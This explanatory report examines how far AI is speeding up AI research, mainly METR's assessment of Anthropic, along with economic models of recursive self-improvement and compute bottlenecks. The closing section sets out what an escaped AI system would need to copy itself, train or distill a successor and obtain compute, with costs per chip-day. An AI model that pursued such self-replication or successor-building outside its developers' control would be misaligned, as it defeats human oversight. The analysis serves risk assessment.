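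People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Models are far better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about such estimates. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. The speed-up has also become harder to measure directly now that developers run several agents at once, as METR (2026) discussed in a February progress report.

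The claim that AI makes someone four times as productive is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict definition. AI makes a company's staff four times as productive if the company would be just as happy to have no AI assistance and staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay called a fourfold gain by that definition very unlikely at the time.

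By August 2026, Anthropic's public position, given in a risk report, was that AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. It had become less confident of this because models had begun to score too close to the maximum on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further gains (Benzinga, 2026). In a private version of the report, Anthropic was less certain, putting its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and adding that it might plausibly have passed that mark (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

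#### METR's investigation

METR had seen the private version during its own investigation. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

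The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
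| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range that would not have surprised METR | about 1.3 to 3 |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained about as much in the last year as they would previously have gained in two. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in this estimate because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Ability also has no natural unit, so the distance between two scores depends on assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Changing these assumptions produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

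METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case including the other companies' models could mislead. The investigation covered only Anthropic, so it gives no figure for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

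The newer, unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to about 1.9, by continuing the faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace. The result surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

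METR considered evidence beyond the index, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. The limit to well-specified tasks matters because the index uses tests with answers that someone can grade, so it will overstate overall progress if judgement has improved more slowly than coding.

#### The withheld evidence

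Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR said that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

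Outsiders can therefore examine only the weakest part of the case, the estimate of 1.9, which could be as low as 1.1 under a different analysis. They have to trust METR about the rest. They have reason to, because METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where the missing evidence affected them. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. But METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions, and readers can't measure that pressure.

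In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI assistance, such as hiring more people or buying more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. As Bot Mutiny notes, METR called this judgement substantially uncertain. If it is correct, and the contributions add together, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its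 earlier pace without the extra help from AI.

The interviews suggest how AI could have had this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

In informal polls in October, staff used emoji reactions to report how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure seems hard to reconcile with the company progressing only twice as fast, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the two may be compatible. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the withheld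 evidence.

Cotra argues that models improve because companies use more training compute and because they find better methods, and that AI speeds up only the second. Suppose that compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

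Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of compute does not change, the pace rises only with the square root of the labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates that around ten times as much is needed, with wide uncertainty. This is close to the staff's 12, but agreement between a very simple model and an emoji poll does not strongly confirm either.

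The second step assumes that the company did not also raise its researchers' compute above the earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but most of a company's research compute is used for experiments. If AI lets researchers test ideas faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute. Tadepalli calculates that counting the growth in compute for experiments brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

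He uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, improving methods three times as fast would take about seven times as much labour. If compute grew by the same factor as labour, it would take only three times as much of each. So a measured threefold speed-up could mean that AI has made researchers about seven times as productive, or only three times.

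Whether the extra compute counts as part of AI's contribution depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made compute more useful, AI was an indirect cause. But an AI system that tried to reproduce the speed-up alone would need the compute as well as the skill. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments has not yet held research back, though it still could. That inference is weaker if the supply of such compute was growing faster at the same time.

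### From assistance to a successor built alone

A company's research can speed up greatly while still depending on people. Suppose that choosing directions and judging results takes a tenth of researchers' time, and that AI does everything else instantly. Research then goes only ten times as fast, because people's share of the work takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. But the research would stop if the people left. So METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't measure how close an AI system is to building a successor alone, and even an estimate of ten wouldn't.

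METR's interviews give more direct evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

An AI system working alone would have to do everything that people did in Anthropic's safety project. It would have to choose a problem worth solving, write a rubric that rewarded the right thing, and then notice that a method that worked on small models did not work properly on large ones. A bad decision about a full training run can waste weeks of work by thousands of chips, while a bad step in a coding session may waste only an afternoon.

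How much judgement the system needs depends on the successor it is trying to make. If an agent such as Alder were trying only to improve a model's score on tasks that a computer can grade, it could try many forms of further training and keep the best result. Agents have already done something close to this in Anthropic's experiments. The resulting successor might be better only at those tasks. Building a more generally capable model involves many decisions that no automatic score can settle, and models were weak at such decisions in METR's November tests.

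Anthropic has two replies to the objection that people still make the decisions that matter most. The first is that AI advances mostly by making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely through brilliant ideas, and that Claude is already good at this kind of work. This is a good reason to expect faster progress under human direction, but it doesn't show that human direction is unnecessary. The second reply is that models may eventually acquire research judgement, just as they learned to explain jokes.

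The rise in Claude's results on the 129 research decisions supports the second reply, though only for small decisions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. This forecast depends on judgement improving about as steadily as the skills Anthropic has measured so far. Coding improved quickly partly because a computer can check a program within minutes, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was right.

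## Would each successor build a still better one?

Each AI system in a chain could build a better successor while progress still slowed at every step. Progress speeds up only if each gain in ability helps research enough to outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the next one. Economists have put this condition into equations, and their rough estimates for 2026 suggest that the feedback from better AI to faster research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. But the feedback is getting stronger, and the data are too poor to rule out an acceleration.

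### The premise missing from Good's argument

Each machine could design a better one, as Good's argument requires, without causing an explosion. Suppose that Alder, the bug-fixing agent, spends 12 months finding a way to halve the compute needed to train a model, and uses the saving to train a more capable successor. If the successor needs 14 months to halve the compute again, and the next system needs 16, progress slows down even though each system is better than the last.

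Good's argument for an explosion also depends on a premise about returns, meaning how much further progress each improvement brings. Returns often fall, because people can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data. This improved models, but a developer gains nothing by doing it again.

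Good might have replied that his machine would far surpass people at everything, so it would find improvements far faster than they do. That would explain a large jump in the speed of research when the machine arrived, but not why research would keep getting faster after the machine had used up the ideas that were easy for it.

In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would be powerful enough to build its own successor autonomously. If that happens, Good's premise will be true, but his conclusion could still be false.

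### How to measure the feedback

Economists describe returns with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output from a 1% increase in one input, with other inputs held fixed. If 1% more fertiliser produces 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3. If the elasticity stays constant, it is the exponent for larger changes, so doubling the fertiliser multiplies the harvest by 2^0.3, or about 1.23.

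Cunningham and colleagues begin with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the amount by which algorithmic efficiency improves each month depends on the research labour available, L, and on the efficiency already reached, A:

monthly improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ is the elasticity of improvement with respect to labour. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and 1−β is the elasticity of improvement with respect to efficiency.

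This second elasticity has to exceed 1 for progress to speed up with no extra labour. Suppose efficiency is at 100 and researchers add 5 a month, or 5%. When efficiency reaches 200, they have to add 10 a month to keep growth at 5% and more than 10 to speed it up, so the monthly improvement must more than double each time efficiency doubles. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more research effort. Estimates for AI algorithms are also below 1 when they leave out AI's own contribution to research.

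The model of recursive self-improvement adds that contribution. Higher efficiency yields a more capable model from the same training compute. The more capable model helps to find further improvements, which raise efficiency again. To get the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it, and they then add the direct effect from Jones's model:

total elasticity = direct effect of efficiency on research + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research)

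In an example with invented numbers, the direct effect is 0.5, and 1% more efficiency produces 2% more capability. If 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.15%, the loop contributes 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 and the total is 0.8. If models become more useful to researchers, so that 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.35%, the loop contributes 0.7 and the total is 1.2. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

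Progress accelerates when the total elasticity is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. At exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals.

### What the threshold does to doubling times

If the total elasticity stays constant, the model implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−elasticity) times as long as the last. That is about 15% longer at an elasticity of 0.8 and about 13% less time at 1.2. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 12 months.

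| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | 242 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 70 months |

At 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 93 months. The first ten take 70 months, and the rest take the remaining 23.

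No real system could follow this curve to its end. After 43 doublings, the next one would take less than a day. A training run that once needed 10²⁶ operations would then need about 10¹³, which one chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could finish in a hundredth of a second. That is too short even to read the training data. The elasticity would have to fall long before then, so the figure of 93 months is not a forecast. The model is more useful for the early part of the curve, where it shows whether doublings are getting shorter and how fast.

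At 0.8, efficiency still grows without limit in the model, but ten doublings, which make it about a thousand times higher, take 20 years instead of six. That gives people far more time to notice that a successor has gone wrong.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

To compare the model with real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition so that the product of three quantities must exceed 1. They had figures for two and calculated how large the third would have to be.

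The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency improves for each 1% increase in research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They set it at 1 because efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. To estimate how efficiency affects capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that METR used in its investigation of Anthropic. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assumed doubling efficiency does the same.

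The remaining quantity is how much a more capable model adds to research effort. For each doubling of efficiency to produce the next, a model must add at least 15% for each point on the index. A doubling adds about 4.5 points, which at 15% each roughly double the research effort, and that is enough to produce the next doubling. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

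The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. By April 2026, staff surveyed about Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

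The 9% estimate could be too high for several reasons. Cunningham and colleagues, like Redwood Research, doubt that the fourfold gain is real. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code to argue that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A gain of exactly twofold would imply only about 4% a point. Labour is also just one input to research, so making people faster raises total research output by less. And the calculation combines a survey about Mythos Preview with a different model's index score.

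The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which the effect probably grew. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds these models increasingly useful, though it doesn't show how much research they produce.

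The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. The same paper lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Using tenfold instead of threefold in the formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which changes the conclusion. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold, as OpenAI's figure suggests, the threshold rises instead. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a short note on an earlier version, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

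METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but part of that speed-up may have come from extra staff and chips, so the finding does not settle the question either.

#### A newer estimate

Tadepalli published a different calculation in October 2026. He objects that the usual models count research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and he separates two kinds of progress.

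In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no compute for its own tasks, but the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same number of chips has to cover all of them. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

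He expresses each as a return that must exceed 1:

| Kind of progress | Best estimate of the return | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An efficiency return of 1.07 means that each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. AI has to become more than twice as efficient to sustain the next doubling. The simulations draw each uncertain input at random from a range that covers the published evidence. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is therefore not the probability of an explosion.

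The capability figure is less secure than it looks because it depends on many assumptions. No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He takes the mix of short and long tasks from 96 tasks in METR's test suite, and calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. METR chose those tasks for testing, so they may not match researchers' daily work. Most of them also have answers that a program can check, whereas research requires judgement, at which models are weaker.

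Tadepalli's result is compatible with the comparison of 9% with 15%, because feedback that is too weak now could become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough at present, while Tadepalli asks whether it would be strong enough in the long run, after AI had taken over most research tasks, if recent rates of improvement continued.

### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

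All of these calculations assume constant elasticities, but the elasticities will probably change. A bottleneck is an input that research needs but that doesn't grow along with the others. As it becomes scarcer relative to the other inputs, a more capable model adds less and less, until a total elasticity that began above 1 falls below 1 and the acceleration ends.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a training process in two parts that each use half of the compute. If AI makes one part ten times as efficient and leaves the other unchanged, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if AI makes that part a thousand times as efficient, the whole process becomes slightly less than twice as efficient, because the other part still uses as much compute as before. There is also a limit to how much some parts can be improved. A program that already uses its chips at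 50% of their full speed can become at most twice as fast.

Tests of current agents show signs of such limits. METR had agents work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap gains at first, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. This is one narrow task that many people had already worked on, so easy gains may have been unusually scarce.

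Human labour remains a bottleneck as long as people have to choose the experiments. This bottleneck disappears if models acquire the judgement to choose them, so it may delay an acceleration rather than prevent one.

Data could also limit progress. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress usually credited to better algorithms came from improvements in data. Cunningham and colleagues respond that whether data limits progress depends on the kind of data. Filtering web text better is probably a one-time gain, but AI systems could help design new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and the supply of these could keep growing. Others have found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data would be less of a constraint.

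Even a temporary acceleration can produce a very large gain. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2 for ten doublings of efficiency, then falls to 0.8 because of a bottleneck. The time per doubling falls from 12 months to about three and a half, then rises back to a year by the twentieth doubling. By then, efficiency has risen about a millionfold in less than 12 years, compared with about 3,000-fold at one doubling a year. People hoping to correct a faulty successor would take little comfort in knowing that the acceleration would end.

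The spurt may also be limited to certain skills. The feedback loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, such as optimising code whose speed a computer can measure. Each successor could be better than the last at making training cheaper but hardly better at running a company or judging a philosophical argument. This gap may not last, though, since a system built only to do well on benchmarks might discover a learning method that helped with everything.

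Money can relieve some bottlenecks. More capable models earn more revenue and attract investment, which pays for more chips and data to build still more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback adds to the feedback through research, so the two together could pass the threshold when neither does alone. Economic feedback is slower, however, because chips and data centres take time to build. It also depends on customers, investors and suppliers, any of whom can refuse to take part.

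### Could better software be enough?

The most dangerous version of the argument requires no new hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that a software-only explosion is plausible once AI can fully automate AI research. Better algorithms would let a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already owns, and those researchers would find even better algorithms. The process could be over in months, before anyone had built a new data centre.

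If AI systems build their own successors, progress accelerates when each doubling of research effort more than doubles the quality of the software. The return to software research is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of effort, so acceleration requires a return above 1. According to Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates, Eth and Davidson put the return between 1 and 4. Other estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Of these four, three exceed 1, but only the estimate for language models has a range that includes no values below 1. The evidence is also less varied than the number of papers suggests. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, say that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on a single earlier study.

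#### The argument about experiments

The strongest objection is that experiments require compute. Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether an idea will work, so they have to train models to find out. A million AI systems doing research on a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whether this stops an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough clever researchers can make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and progress has a maximum speed however many researchers there are. Davidson calculates these maximum speeds in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assuming that labour and compute start out equally important.

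| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the present speed |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

One well-known estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were similar, an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers would make software progress only about six times as fast. That pace would not last, because each new idea would take more experiments to find than the one before.

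Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher figure for AI research. The economic estimates come from factories where the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would multiply AI labour many thousands of times. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. Abundant AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and test ideas on smaller models. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments.

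A sceptic can answer that algorithmic progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, and that better algorithms do not raise this number. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips. This reply is good but not decisive, because the number of researchers grew very quickly over the same period, and their extra effort may have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments.

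Davidson concludes that limited compute is unlikely to hold back a software explosion early on but may well do so later. He defines an explosion as efficiency rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year on the same hardware, and puts the chance of one, despite the bottleneck, at 10% to 40%. That range is his own judgement, from a rough research note published by Forethought.

#### What the companies' spending shows

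Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution at AI companies directly, using data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. Compute and staff are probably substitutes if companies responded by using far more compute per employee, and probably complements if that ratio hardly changed.

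Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour depended on how they measured the compute input. It was 2.58 when they counted raw compute, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes, and −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because single operations became cheaper, while the largest models grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive.

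If the first result is right, an explosion is possible as long as returns to research are high enough. If the second is right, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as technology advanced. Progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data cannot show which of the two models is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption holds constant the number of full-scale experiments, whose effect the second model is supposed to measure. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their study shows that the economic case against a software explosion is unproven, but it gives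 little support to the case for one.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written for Epoch AI, Josephson says that much also depends on whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If the best ideas help only at great scale, researchers with fixed compute will struggle to find them. A study that Tadepalli cites offers some support for this worry. It found that efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but that only about a 2.6-fold gain would have appeared regardless of scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that companies may have found ideas that suit large models because they were building large models, and that a system with fixed compute might look for other ideas and find them.

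#### Too many researchers at once

Even with plenty of chips, some work has to happen in order. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Training a model is similar, since each step starts from the result of the previous one. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and find out what the others have learned.

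Standard models allow for some duplicated work, but they still assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing and combining the work can raise that limit. If those tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, an explosion happens as in the standard model. If they improve more slowly, but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

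Trammell does not claim that this limit will prevent an explosion. Copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share their records instantly, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people, though copies that think alike are more likely to make the same mistakes. The limit also applies only to the number of successors, and they could become more intelligent as well as more numerous.

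### What would settle the dispute?

Early rates of improvement will not show whether the process is fizzling out or heading for an explosion. In the worked example, the second doubling takes 13.8 months in the first case and 10.4 months in the second. An error of a few months in measuring efficiency would hide the difference, and growth in staff and chips would make it even harder to see. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that almost all the useful evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

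Companies could instead measure each link in the loop separately. In Tadepalli's analysis, the most valuable figure is how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his simulations about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together. Published estimates differ by a factor of ten. But his model leaves out compute for experiments, so even an exact figure would not resolve the objection that Davidson and his critics are debating.

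An experiment inside a company could test that objection. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing what they achieve. If extra labour achieves little without extra compute, the two are complements. Such a trial would be expensive with human researchers, but AI agents could supply the labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

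A company could run another trial to test the link behind the 15% and 9% figures, randomly assigning researchers to an older or a newer model and measuring how much more research the group with the newer model completed. Redwood Research thinks the disagreement over how much AI raises productivity is unusually tractable, because credible measurements would change views on both sides. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. Researchers could test Trammell's limit by setting larger and larger groups of agents to work on one problem for a fixed time and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

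Good measurements of this kind could show whether the feedback is above the threshold during the test. They would be less useful for predicting how long it would stay there, because the bottleneck that ends a spurt may not appear until AI labour is thousands of times more abundant than in any experiment.

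## How much computing power would a successor need, and could an AI system get it?

An AI system could keep a copy of an open-weight model running for less than $100 a day, whereas training a leading model from random weights can cost more than $100 million. The compute side of the counterargument is that, because of this gap, a system that escaped its developer might make many copies of itself but could not afford a much better successor. The gap was still wide in December 2026, but it shrinks every year, and it offers no protection against a system that already works inside a developer's data centres.

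### From a copy to a leading model

Running a copy of a mid-sized open-weight model takes only one or two chips. In the Palisade experiment, Air and colleagues ran models with 27 and 35 billion weights on one A100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and a model with 122 billion weights on two of the newer H100s. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, a copy of either smaller model costs $48 a day to run, and a copy of the larger one costs $96. Rents vary with the chip, the contract and demand, so every cost based on $2 is approximate.

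Further training can be cheaper still. It takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. Training Qwen3.6-27B, the model that completed Palisade's four-machine chain, on 100 million tokens would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 11 hours, for a little over $20. In practice the job would use several chips for a shorter time, because training a model takes more memory than running it. This much training would probably not make the model much more capable. Reinforcement learning usually costs more per task, because the model has to attempt each task many times.

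Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's ability with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute. A system that distilled itself would likewise get a successor that was easier to copy but no more capable. To get a more capable successor, it would have to distill a model stronger than itself. It could pay a company for access to such a model, but the company could close the account.

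| What the system makes | Chip time | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy of a 27-billion-weight model | 1 chip | $48 a day |
| Running copy of a 122-billion-weight model | 2 chips | $96 a day |
| 27-billion-weight model with further training on 100 million tokens | 11 chip-hours | About $20 |
| Distilled model, at 3% of 10²⁶ operations | 87,000 chip-days | About $4 million |
| Leading model from random weights, at 10²⁶ operations | 2.9 million chip-days | About $140 million |

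The distillation figure is the least reliable in the table because it applies DistilBERT's 3% to a model vastly larger than BERT, the model DistilBERT imitated.

### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Developers usually keep secret how many operations they use to train their models. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage that backslashN (2026) quotes in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. These totals include reinforcement learning and other later stages as well as the initial training on text.

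So 10²⁶ is a generous estimate for most leading Claude models of 2026, though perhaps not for the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the Mythos and Fable models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models, and he considers 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. Other developers might also need more compute than Anthropic for the same result. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures.

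A chip such as the H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but during training it spends much of its time waiting for data. Suppose it averages 4 × 10¹⁴, or 40% of its full speed. The cost of the run then follows in four steps:

1. 10²⁶ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
2. 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds a day = 2.9 million chip-days
3. 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 10,000 chips = 290 days
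4. 2.9 million chip-days × 24 hours × $2 = about $140 million

With 50,000 chips, the run would take 58 days and cost the same.

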